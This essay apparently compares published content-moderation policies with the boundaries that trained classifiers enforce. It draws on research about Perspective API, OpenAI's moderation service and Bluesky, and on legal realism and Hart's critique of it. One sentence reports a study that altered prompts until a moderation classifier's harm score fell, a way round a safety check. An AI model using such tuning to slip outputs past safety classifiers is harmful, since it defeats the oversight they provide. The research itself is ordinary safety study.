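# Is the Real Content Rule the Written Policy or the Classifier That Enforces It?

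## How does a written rule about harm become a verdict on a post or a prompt?

Content moderation is deciding which posts, images, messages and machine-written answers an online service will carry. Social networks do it, and so do companies that run AI chatbots, which may check both what a user types (the prompt) and what the model writes back. These companies publish a written policy that tells users which content they prohibit. No staff could check everything on a large service against that policy, so companies also train classifiers, which are models that take in a text or an image and return a score or label for a category such as hate or self-harm. According to *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), classifiers and frontline reviewers together make the vast majority of decisions on any large platform, and the reviewers are mostly not allowed to use their own discretion.

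This makes it hard to say whether the rule people live under is the published policy or the trained model's boundary between allowed and prohibited content. A user can read the policy to see whether a comment may stay up, but the outcome depends on later steps, most of them not public, and each step can use a different definition of harm.

### From policy to verdict

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, divides moderation into operationalisation and enforcement. Operationalisation turns an abstract concept, such as toxicity, into something that people or machines can measure. In moderation, it includes writing instructions, collecting labelled examples and choosing cut-off scores. Enforcement applies these to actual content.

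In an invented example, a newspaper's comment section has a policy against "content that demeans people because of their ethnicity, nationality or religion". Under an article about fishing quotas, a reader writes, "Typical islanders. They'd sell their own grandmother for a quota."

The written policy does not settle whether islanders are an ethnic group or whether a stock joke demeans anyone. A longer policy would help a little. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. Most of Meta's policy is detailed instructions for enforcement.

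The people who label training examples still need an answer, so somebody writes annotation guidelines that tell them how to label. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that rules for frontline use are meant to be black and white, with as little room for personal judgement as possible. Suppose the newspaper's guidelines count a regional group as an ethnic one if it has its own dialect. The islanders have their own dialect, so the joke now falls under the ban because of a sentence that no reader of the policy has seen.

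Real guidelines develop in much the same way. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. The team regularly discussed cases where outside annotators and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions. Majumdar and colleagues set out to label Bluesky posts strictly by Bluesky's official definitions, but after a trial on 100 posts they had to write their own codebook, with extra rules for areas such as artistic nudity, figurative violent language and political criticism. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so outsiders cannot check the codebook against them. Guidelines can even depart from the public definition, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports of the toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary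 Jigsaw has offered since 2017.

Next, the newspaper's annotators label thousands of old comments, among them a joke about mountain villagers. Two annotators mark the joke as hateful, but the third, who grew up with such jokes, does not. The dataset records it as "hateful". Palla and colleagues point out that such disagreements leave inconsistencies in the data, and that relabelling old examples when the guidelines change is often impractical. A dataset can therefore contain labels made under several versions of the rule.

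The choice of examples also matters because harmful content is rare. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017% of a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users. Random sampling would have given annotators very few examples of it, so the team added texts that the existing model scored either high or close to 0.5, where it was least certain. The existing model's scores therefore helped determine which texts people labeled for the next one.

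Training then adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, until its scores fit the labels. Because the labels don't include reasons, a model trained on the villagers joke may have learned to detect the insult to a group, or only the word "typical" before a plural noun. Markov and colleagues found that early versions of OpenAI's classifier made this kind of mistake, rating the phrase "black women." by itself as hateful with high confidence. They added 69,000 artificial examples that paired the same insults with groups of people and with harmless objects, such as a "black blanket", so that neither the insult nor the group name alone would predict the label. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

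When the islanders joke arrives, the finished classifier gives it a score, say 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The newspaper has chosen a threshold of 0.80, the score above which it acts, so the joke stays up. With a threshold of 0.70, the newspaper would have removed it under the same policy and the same model.

Platforms also choose what "acting" on a post means. On Bluesky, the label for discrimination against protected groups puts a warning in front of a post by default, while the label for rudeness hides it. If a moderator labeled the islanders joke as discrimination, readers could still click through the warning to see it, but if the moderator labeled it as rude, it would disappear from most people's feeds.

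Human review may come last or not happen at all. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examines labels on 10.6 million Bluesky posts from 2025 and uses the delay between post and label to infer whether a machine or a person applied the label. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for pornography, which suggests automated labeling, and 13 days for discrimination, which suggests human review. Bluesky's transparency report confirms this division. A reviewer can look at the surrounding conversation, which many classifiers never receive, but after 13 days most of a post's readers have probably already seen it.

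The enforced rule is the pattern of what a service actually blocks or allows after the classifier, threshold, human review and appeals. In the newspaper's case, the written policy doesn't settle whether the joke is allowed, the guidelines prohibit it, and the enforced rule permits it.

### Where the line runs

The trained model and its threshold together determine the decision boundary, the line between content the system flags and content it lets through. The table compares the scores of five comments with how a careful reader would apply the newspaper's policy to them. The comments and scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.80.

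| Comment | Under the written policy | Score | System's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migrants are vermin. Drive them out." | Prohibited | 0.97 | Flagged | Correct |
| "My grandmother was deaf, Jewish and the best baker in town." | Allowed | 0.84 | Flagged | False positive |
| "Typical islanders. They'd sell their own grandmother for a quota." | Open to dispute | 0.74 | Not flagged | Depends on the reading |
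| "Funny how the till is always short when one of *them* is on shift." | Prohibited | 0.31 | Not flagged | False negative |
| "The ferry was late again." | Allowed | 0.02 | Not flagged | Correct |

A false positive is content that the system flags although the written policy allows it. A false negative is prohibited content that the system misses. Moving the threshold trades some errors of one kind for errors of the other, but no threshold sorts this table correctly, because the remark about the baker scores higher than the remark about the till. Training set that order, and the operator can't change it by moving the threshold.

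The two errors are hard to measure in a live system, since somebody has to decide what the policy requires. Singh and colleagues made these judgements by hand for Bluesky. Of 1,000 posts that the service had labelled, they judged 83.7% harmful under its definitions. They also found 27 harmful posts in a separate random sample of 1,000, and the service had labelled only 6 of them. The second result rests on very few posts, and the first probably overstates the false positives, since the researchers read replies without the conversation around them. Still, the service missed enough harmful posts to suggest that its enforced rule is much more permissive than its written one.

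Images go through the same chain, and Bluesky's treatment of them is unusually open to view. An outside company, Hive, supplies a classifier that scores each picture for more than a hundred visual concepts. A set of rules, whose code Bluesky published in 2024, then turns some of those scores into labels. A self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces the self-harm label, and a sexual-activity score of 0.90 or more produces the pornography label. As Singh and colleagues observe, a picture that scores 0.89 for sexual activity gets the same treatment as one that scores 0.10. They examined 36 harmful images that the system had missed. In 22 of them a relevant score had fallen short of its threshold. In the other 14 the classifier had returned high scores for concepts that no rule mentioned, so the scores had no effect. (Bluesky may have changed the rules since 2024, but the public version reproduced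 311 of 336 actual labelling decisions.)

A classifier also judges cases that no policy drafter considered. When something new turns up, a person reading the policy can notice that it isn't mentioned, but a classifier returns a score for any input. It scores a new kind of picture by its resemblance to the pictures in the training data. Among the posts that carried Bluesky's self-harm label, Singh and colleagues found a cluster that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. The users had posted it to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. Bluesky defines the label as covering content that promotes self-harm, which these posts plainly did not do. Probably nobody at Bluesky or Hive had decided how to treat historical photographs of whipping scars, yet the system gave the whole group of posts the same label.

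### Classifiers that receive the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the labelled texts have in common. Such a classifier has a fixed list of categories, and changing a rule requires new labels and new training. Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation service for developers work this way.

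A policy-in-prompt classifier takes the policy text as input along with each item it judges. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone may download, the developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The developer changes the rule by editing the policy text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a different design, in which the system looks up similar past cases and counts a vote from each one that is similar enough. Its operators change the rule by relabelling the precedents.

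Even when a model reads the policy in its prompt, the written policy and the boundary may not coincide. The text in the prompt may differ from the one users read, and Palla and colleagues treat it as a separate document written for a machine. When Majumdar and colleagues wanted to give models Bluesky's detailed rules, they had to assemble part of them from Hive's technical documentation, and a language model did some of the drafting. Learned boundaries also remain, since OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. Because reading a policy for every item is slow and costly, the company uses small conventional classifiers in some domains to select the content that the tool examines, and the tool never checks the rest against the policy. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still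 be more accurate than a model that reads the policy. Experiments are needed to establish whether a model follows the policy it receives.

### Three jobs, and one service that does them all

A harm classifier can do three different jobs. It can block content in a live product, as OpenAI's internal tool does when it stops unsafe pictures and videos while they are being generated. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that most closed AI models that companies offer over the internet have some filter of this kind built in. A classifier can also remove the texts it flags from training data, so that a new model never learns from them. And it can grade a model's outputs, so that researchers can report how harmful the model is. The last two jobs are common in research. Among 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues found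 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

OpenAI's moderation service has done all three. Developers use it to screen what their users write and what their chatbots answer. OpenAI lists the service among its training-data filters in the system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with that model in 2025. The 2026 card for GPT-5.6 mentions only "safety classifiers". *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) used the service to grade chatbot answers, taking the highest of its category scores as the measure of harm and altering the numerical form of the prompt until that score fell.

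The service's rule is also only partly public. In its current documentation, OpenAI lists 13 categories, each with a short description. Hate, for example, is content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race, religion or disability, while abuse of an unprotected group (the example is chess players) counts as harassment. For each text or image, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for every category, plus one overall flag. Neither the documentation nor OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a fuller description of the current model, gives the scores at which the flags switch on. The second document does give an accuracy figure for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. But these figures summarise performance over all possible thresholds, so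 they can't be used to work out which ones OpenAI chose. Saglam and Kalogerias state that the mapping from scores to flags is internal to the service.

In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means pornography or "a woman in a short skirt". The thread also includes a suggestion that OpenAI publish the threshold with each result. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. That is reasonable advice for a developer with the time to test thresholds, but anyone who relies on the flag alone adopts a boundary that OpenAI has set and not disclosed.

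The published categories also cover less than their descriptions suggest. Seven of the 13, including hate and harassment, work only on text, and an image sent without text automatically scores 0 in them. A racist cartoon with no text would fit the description of hate but score 0 for it. The documentation states this limit, and it also warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so developers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them even if the category descriptions stay the same.

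## What did legal realists mean by saying that law is what courts do?

Lawyers have long dealt with gaps like the one between the newspaper's written policy and its enforced rule. A court may apply a statute in a way that surprises anyone who has only read the text. Legal realists, whose movement flourished in American law schools in the 1920s and 1930s, looked for the law in what courts and officials do, rather than in the text of rules alone. Some of them wrote as if the text were not law at all.

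### The bad man's question

The idea predates the legal realist movement. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, described legal study as training in prediction. He argued that because the state uses force to carry out judges' orders, people want to know when it will be used against them, and they pay lawyers to tell them. Lawyers base their predictions on statutes, textbooks and old cases. A lawyer who writes up a contract dispute doesn't mention that the client wore a white hat, because the lawyer expects it to make no difference to what the court does.

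Holmes proposed looking at the law as a "bad man" would, to keep moral feeling out of the forecast. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics, but he does want to keep his money and stay out of jail. He isn't interested in axioms or principles, only in what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do to him. Holmes agreed with him, and said that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious." On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things. The duty to keep a contract means only that you will have to pay damages if you break it. The bad man also sees no difference between a fine and a tax if he pays the same sum for the same act.

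Holmes expected some listeners to find this cynical and told them it wasn't. He thought the practice of law tends to make people better, and he used the bad man to teach students where law ends and morality begins. Holmes also wanted to correct the belief that judges reach their decisions by logic alone. A judge can always make a ruling look logical, for instance by finding an unstated condition in a contract. But Holmes thought the judge usually finds it there because of some belief about good policy or the habits of the community, often one the judge has never put into words.

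### From Pound to the taxi companies

Roscoe Pound, later dean of Harvard Law School, gave the gap its usual name in *Law in Books and Law in Action* (1910). The paper begins with Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn, who plan to free Jim by digging under the cabin that holds him. Tom insists on using table knives because he has read that this is how it's done. The knives are useless, so the boys dig with picks and agree to call them knives. Courts do something similar when they keep an old rule in name and quietly decide cases by another.

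According to the abstract of a French translation, *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* (2022), Pound traced the divergence to legal thinking that had lost touch with ideas of social justice, statutes that were too rigid and individualistic, and slow, expensive administration. He still wanted statutes to guide decisions, but with wide room for judges to fit them to each case. His phrase has since come to cover two different gaps, one between statutes and court decisions and the other between court decisions and daily practice.

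Karl Llewellyn, a professor at Columbia, was less cautious than Pound. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), he wrote a sentence that critics have quoted ever since: "What these officials do about disputes is, to my mind, the law itself." These officials included sheriffs, clerks, jailers and lawyers as well as judges. He admitted that some rules, such as those on tax forms or on fencing lift shafts, have little to do with disputes, but he thought the main thing was still what officials would do about them. Officials act with a certain regularity, and a lawyer who knows it can predict what they will do tomorrow. Llewellyn explained precedent in the same way, as an official repeating what he or his predecessor did in similar circumstances, much as a person forms a habit. He relied more on what judges had done with precedents than on what they had said about them.

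Jerome Frank, a practising lawyer, gave the boldest version of the claim that law is what courts do. His *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) describes a dispute between two taxi companies. A Kentucky company had a contract that gave it the sole right to look for customers at a railway station, and a rival ignored the contract. Kentucky's courts regarded such contracts as unlawful monopolies, so the company's lawyer had its owners form a new company in Tennessee, which could sue in the federal courts instead. The lower federal courts upheld the contract, and the US Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three.

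Frank said that before that last ruling there was no law yet between the two companies, only lawyers' guesses. Two more votes for the minority would have reversed the result. If the rival's owners had lacked the money or patience to appeal, the lower court's decision would have been the settled law for both families. Frank concluded that the law, for a particular person and a particular set of facts, is either a past decision on those facts or a guess about a future one.

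Frank was arguing against colleagues who described law as complete and certain, above all Joseph Beale of Harvard. Michigan's highest court had changed its mind several times about whether an injured person could collect extra damages as a punishment. Beale reasoned that these rulings couldn't themselves be law, since the law doesn't change back and forth a dozen times in a few years. Frank replied that each ruling was final for the people in the case and made a real difference to them, whatever Beale chose to call it. (He put the wish for perfectly certain law down to a childish longing for an infallible father, a theory that has aged less well than the taxi story.)

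### Two claims under one slogan

The slogan that law is what courts do can be a strong claim or a moderate one. The strong claim is that law consists only of decisions and predictions of decisions. Holmes made this claim in his definition of duty, as did Frank when he remarked that no law exists on a set of facts until a court has ruled. The moderate claim is that legal texts leave many cases open, so anyone who wants to know the law has to study decisions as well as texts. On this view, the texts can still settle most everyday matters.

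The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart took both claims seriously. In "Persistent Questions", the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called the realists' sayings "great exaggerations of some truths about law", and he gave a good example of the moderate claim. An English statute of 1837 requires people to sign their wills, but the word "sign" doesn't settle every case. A judge has to decide whether somebody has signed if they wrote only initials, used a false name, or had another person guide their hand, or if they wrote their full and correct name at the top of the first page instead of the bottom of the last.

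Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* uses a rule that bans vehicles from a park to explain why better drafting wouldn't solve the problem. Cars, buses and motorcycles belong to the rule's core, where everybody agrees that the word "vehicle" applies. A child's electric toy car belongs to the penumbra, where some of the usual grounds for using the word are present and others are missing. The drafters couldn't foresee everything people might bring into a park, so they hadn't fully decided what they wanted. They had chosen quiet over cars, but they had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. When the toy car turns up, somebody has to make that choice, which makes the word "vehicle" a little more definite.

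An official can avoid the choice by always treating some feature of the plain cases, such as a motor and wheels, as decisive. This makes outcomes predictable, but Hart objected that it also decides unforeseen cases in advance, including some that the drafters would have wanted to exclude from the rule.

Hart conceded to the realists that judges make law in the penumbra, and that the best a lawyer can offer there is often a cautious prediction. But he thought most legal life takes place in the core, where people apply rules to themselves without asking an official.

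Lon Fuller, a Harvard professor who debated Hart in 1958, doubted that words alone could fix even the core. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined local patriots who want to put a military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order and is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was challenging the core and had no particular quarrel with the penumbra. If Fuller was right, two officials can agree on the meaning of every word in a rule and still disagree about an apparently easy case, because they have different purposes in mind. The example doesn't show that such cases are common, though. A ban on vehicles keeps ordinary cars out of the park on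 almost any view of its purpose.

### Why a duty is more than a forecast

Hart made several arguments against the strong claim, some broader than others. He first argued that courts themselves depend on rules. A woman who orders a stranger to pay a fine is a judge only if some rule gives her office that power. Without such rules, Hart argued, nothing would distinguish a court's decision from a private person's, so law can't consist only of decisions. He admitted that a careful realist could accept this and say that the slogan was only ever about the rules that impose duties on ordinary people.

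Hart's next argument concerns the judge. Suppose a judge on a country's final court has to decide whether to fine a man who rode a motorcycle through the park. If "he had a duty to keep out" means "this court will probably fine him", she has to predict her own decision. A forecast can't help her, because it depends on the decision she hasn't made yet. She needs a reason to decide one way or the other. In his account, the judge takes the rule as a guide and its breach as the justification for the punishment. A spectator may treat the same rule as a sign that punishment is likely, but that is irrelevant to the judge's purpose. The legal philosopher John Finnis regards this objection as decisive and calls sceptical realism poor legal theory for ignoring it.

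The argument is strongest for the highest court. A trial judge can sensibly ask what the court of appeal would do, and may even rule accordingly. Appeal judges can ask the same about the court above them, but the highest court has no court above it whose decisions it could predict.

Hart's discussion of duty in another chapter of the book, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, applies to everybody else. A man may have a duty to report for military service but no chance of being punished, because he has bribed the police or escaped abroad. If a statement of duty were a prediction of punishment, it would be a contradiction to say that he has a duty but no chance of being punished. Yet people say such things all the time and are understood.

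Hart then described an observer who watches a traffic signal and notices that when the light turns red, the cars will probably stop. For this observer the light is a sign of what people will do, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view and the observer's the external one. An accurate account of how likely the cars are to stop could still leave out the fact that there is a rule.

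Hart accepted that some people, like Holmes's bad man, obey the law only to avoid trouble, and that the external point of view comes close to describing how the law figures in their lives. He objected that the prediction theory describes everybody as a bad man. Most people use rules to plan, to make claims and to admit fault, and a theory of law has to account for both groups.

Realists had also observed that judges often reach a result by instinct and then look for a rule to cite. Hart compared this with chess. An experienced player moves a bishop without thinking about the rules, and a baby may push the same piece to the same square by accident, but only the player has followed a rule. We can tell because the player would cite the rule if somebody challenged the move, and objects when others break it. A rule can therefore govern a decision that nobody consciously derived from it. Some judges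 may only pretend to follow rules, citing them to justify their hunches. Hart thought it evident that most don't, but he offered no count of cases.

Hart compared predicting court decisions to predicting chess moves. We can predict that a player will move the bishop diagonally because we know that the player accepts the rule. In the same way, he argued, lawyers can often predict what courts will decide because judges treat legal rules as standards they have to follow. In such cases, the realist's prediction depends on the rule it was supposed to replace.

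### A scorer who can be wrong

None of this fully resolves the problem of final decisions. The eighteenth-century bishop Benjamin Hoadly maintained that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver, a line that the realists' forerunner John Chipman Gray liked to repeat. If a supreme court misreads a statute, pointing out the error changes nobody's rights. The ruling stands until the legislature passes a new statute, which the same court then interprets. It may therefore seem pedantic to insist that such a court can be wrong.

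Hart answered by describing a game. At first the players keep score themselves, applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can, and they mostly agree. Later they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, so a player's own opinion of the score no longer affects the result. But it would be odd to call that opinion a prediction of what the scorer will announce, because the player is still applying the scoring rule, and so is the scorer. The scorer can still make mistakes. If the scorer is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

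Hart described a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. People might enjoy it if the scorer were fairly consistent, but no ruling could be right or wrong, and players could only try to predict the rulings. The strong realist claim describes every legal system as if it were this game.

The two games differ because the scorer in an ordinary game must follow the core of the scoring rule. In the rule's penumbra, even that scorer has to choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart never denied that judges have discretion too. He held only that they have less discretion than the scorer in the imaginary game.

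A few bad rulings don't stop a match from being cricket, but if they become frequent, or if the scorer rejects the scoring rule altogether, at some point the players either refuse to accept the rulings or end up playing scorer's discretion. Hart didn't say how many bad rulings this takes. For a rule to still bind judges, he wrote, they must generally comply with it, and when one of them doesn't, most of those involved must treat this as wrong and criticise it, even if nobody can undo the result. So to tell which game is being played, one has to know how people respond to the errors as well as how many there are.

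### Fuller's demands on officials

Officials could satisfy Hart's conditions with rules that the public never sees, but Fuller asked for more. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he told of a king named Rex who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways. At one stage Rex writes a code and decides all disputes by it but keeps it secret, and his subjects complain that they can't know the rules. Later he publishes a clear and consistent code, but his judgments have no visible connection with it.

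Fuller derived eight requirements from these failures, including that rules must be public and that officials must follow the declared rules. He admitted that few people read statutes, but those who do can criticise them, and others learn the rules from their example. Publication also lets people check whether judges and other officials have departed from the rules. He thought that agreement between the declared rule and official action was the most complicated requirement. Bribery, prejudice, indifference or an honest misreading can destroy it.

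All legal systems fall short of these standards to some degree. But Fuller believed that a ruler who failed completely at any one of them had no legal system at all, however regular his decisions were. He had already argued in the 1958 debate that a repeated pattern in officials' behaviour was not enough to deserve loyalty as law. Even if a realist studied King Rex's judgments for years and learned to predict them well, Rex's subjects would still have a grievance, because he told them to follow one set of rules and judged them by another.

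### What the realists can answer

Defenders of the realists have mostly replied that Hart refuted a definition the realists didn't need. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes had a taste for radical rhetoric and claimed more than he meant to establish, and that later readers distorted his views by treating him as an early version of Frank or of Hart. Frank makes a large concession in a footnote to his own book, where he calls his emphasis on judges artificial, restricts his definition to "court law" as it matters to practising lawyers and their clients, and remarks that anyone may define "law" as he pleases. Llewellyn also retreated, conceding in the 1951 edition of *The Bramble Bush* that his famous sentence was at best a very partial statement of the truth.

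In a later text, reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Pound on the Ideal Element of Law*, Pound separated the body of authoritative rules, techniques and ideals from the work of deciding cases. People call both "law", and he thought Llewellyn's sentence fitted only the second.

*Hart's positivism*, a set of lecture notes by the philosopher Michael Green, gives a more combative answer: for the realists, how judges will rule is the question that people really care about. This is often true of clients. The owners of the taxi company wanted to know whether they would win, and an account of the internal point of view would not have helped them. It is less true of someone who has lost and wants to argue on appeal that the court made a mistake, because that person needs a standard other than the ruling itself.

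Brian Leiter, the best-known recent defender of the realists, argues in *Legal Realism and Legal Positivism Reconsidered* (2001) that they were offering an empirical theory about judges, not a definition of law. According to this theory, judges' response to the facts explains the outcome of cases that reach appeal courts better than legal rules do. The theory needs something like Hart's account of law, because one can't say that the rules failed to determine a decision without a way to tell which rules were legally valid.

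This reply abandons the strong claim, and I think rightly, because the objections from the judge and the scorer leave that claim with little support. It still leaves open how much of what officials do can be explained by their rules, a question Hart never tested. The answer may differ from one court to another, and appeal courts are a biased sample because people seldom pay to appeal a case that the text clearly settles.

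The dispute leaves three questions about any enforcer, whether a court, a scorer or, perhaps, a classifier: whether its decision is final, whether the decision can be wrong, and by what standard. The formal rules of appeal don't fully determine whether a decision is final, since a ruling that the loser can't afford to challenge is final for the loser. In Hart's terms, a decision can be wrong if the people involved still treat some rule as binding on the enforcer and object when a ruling departs from it. To judge whether it is wrong, Hart would start with the settled meaning of the text, and Fuller with its purpose and what the officials had publicly declared. Someone whose only standard is the enforcer's past decisions can call a new decision inconsistent or surprising, but can't say that the whole series was mistaken.

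## What rules do toxicity classifiers apply that nobody wrote down?

The natural test of a classifier's decisions is whether they match the definition it is supposed to apply. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, had two definitions, one for the public and one for the people who labelled its training data. Some comments were toxic under only one of them.

Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. It closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. Perspective's faults are better documented than those of its rivals, largely because Jigsaw published some of the training data and its own bias tests. Hartmann and colleagues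 warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than tools outsiders can't inspect.

### Two definitions of toxicity

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a ...", so a comment must be both ill-mannered and likely to drive people away. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes the guidelines given to raters, which instead covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues read this as requiring only one of the two conditions. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters assumed rude comments always drive people away, in which case they may not have noticed the difference. Researchers kept repeating the public definition, as Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) did in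 *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study of how raters' identities affect their labels.

The guidelines cover everything that the public definition covers and a good deal more. Suppose three readers comment on the newspaper's article about a new ferry timetable. One writes, "Shut up, you moron, and get off this page." This is rude and likely to make somebody leave, so it is toxic under both definitions. Another writes, "This timetable is bloody useless." That is rude too, but hardly anyone would leave the discussion because of it, so it is toxic only under the guidelines. The third writes politely, "I'm a reporter, and I'll be printing the name of everyone who replies here." This is neither rude nor unreasonable, but many people would stop commenting, so it too is toxic only under the guidelines.

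Remarks like the one about the timetable are probably common. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media once toxic posts disappeared from their feeds, and a Twitter study in which toxic conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than others. If rudeness often keeps people talking, many rude comments don't meet the second half of the public definition, yet Perspective's training labels marked them as toxic.

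The model learned only from labelled comments, not from either definition. At least ten crowdworkers scored each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". They had eight examples to guide them and couldn't see the conversation the comment came from. Jigsaw merged their answers into one label. The finished service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so anything after that point didn't affect the score.

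Some of Perspective's models were trained without a definition of toxicity. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million comments, going back to 2007, along with its moderators' decisions and tags. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that the moderators had rejected most of the unwanted comments under a single tag, "inflammatory", and would probably have used finer tags if they had known what Jigsaw would do with them. Jigsaw used the data to train a model that predicts whether a comment would be rejected, and other news sites adopted it. The model could therefore rate a comment on one of those sites as likely to be rejected because it resembled one that a moderator in New York had turned down ten years earlier. Llewellyn explained precedent in a similar way, as officials repeating what they had done before.

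### Reading a rule off the errors

An outsider who can't inspect a model's internals can still send it texts and study the scores. One odd score means little, because every classifier makes some errors that follow no pattern. A systematic error is more informative, because a researcher can state it as a rule and test that rule on new texts.

The most controlled way to find an unwritten rule is to write sentences that differ in a single word. Suppose a researcher suspects that the newspaper's classifier scores sentences about gay people differently. She writes the template "My neighbour is ___ and teaches the piano" and fills the gap with various words. The sentence scores 0.06 with "tall", 0.31 with "straight" and 0.84 with "gay" (these scores are invented). The newspaper's threshold for blocking is 0.80, so it would block only the last version.

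Nothing else in the sentence has changed, so the difference of 0.53 between "straight" and "gay" must come from the word itself or from its interaction with the mention of piano teachers. To rule out the interaction, the researcher repeats the test with bus drivers, cousins and dentists, and finds a similar difference each time. The topic of sexuality can't explain the difference either, because "straight" raises the same topic. She then tries an abusive template, "My ___ neighbour is an idiot", which scores 0.95 with "straight" and 0.97 with "gay". The difference shrinks to 0.02 because the insult has already pushed the score close to its maximum of 1, so the word matters most in sentences that are otherwise harmless.

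The researcher can now write down the rule that a comment describing someone as gay counts as toxic, even if it says nothing bad about them. Neither the newspaper's policy nor its annotation guidelines contain this rule, and the people who wrote them would probably be appalled by it. It is debatable whether this is really a rule or only a repeated mistake. The test doesn't explain why the model behaves this way, and it covers only the sentences the researcher thought of.

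HateCheck, a set of functional tests that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, groups short sentences by what they test, such as negated hate, swearing for emphasis or slurs used in solidarity. Each sentence is labelled hateful or not, and many share a word with a sentence that has the opposite label. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, for example, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful. A classifier that flags both has probably reacted to the word they share. HateCheck shows which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong, which an overall accuracy figure would not.

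Templates and test suites consist mostly of sentences that researchers made up. To learn how classifiers score ordinary speech, researchers compare the scores of real posts by different groups of speakers. These comparisons are harder to interpret, because one group may actually write more abuse than another. Somebody has to judge the posts independently before a difference in scores counts as an error.

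### Naming a group

The piano teacher's case closely follows a real one. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that their own classifier rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. They measured the problem using templates and a list of 51 identity terms. According to Rieder and Skop, it arose because some of these terms appeared more often in toxic training comments than in other training comments. People who abuse gay men tend to use the word "gay", and the training data contained too few ordinary uses of the word to balance the abusive ones.

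To correct this, Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles that contained the terms, on the assumption that an encyclopedia article isn't toxic. OpenAI's artificial sentences about black blankets served a similar purpose. The remedy worked well for the terms on the list, but it doesn't help groups that the people choosing the list overlook.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether the companies that sell moderation had solved the problem. Between March and August 2024, they sent five million queries to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI has since replaced the model they tested. The texts came from four English datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples, and covered eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and disabled people.

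One experiment used pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. The researchers matched 34 neutral words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding majority, which gave them about 35,000 pairs, nearly three-quarters from Dixon's templates and the rest from real posts. They then compared the toxicity scores within each pair. Words for LGBTQ people raised the score on every service and in every set of sentences. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24. With a threshold of 0.50, that shift would flag any harmless sentence that would otherwise have scored between 0.26 and 0.50.

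But the services did not penalise every minority. Words for Latino people mostly scored lower than the matching words for white people. OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall.

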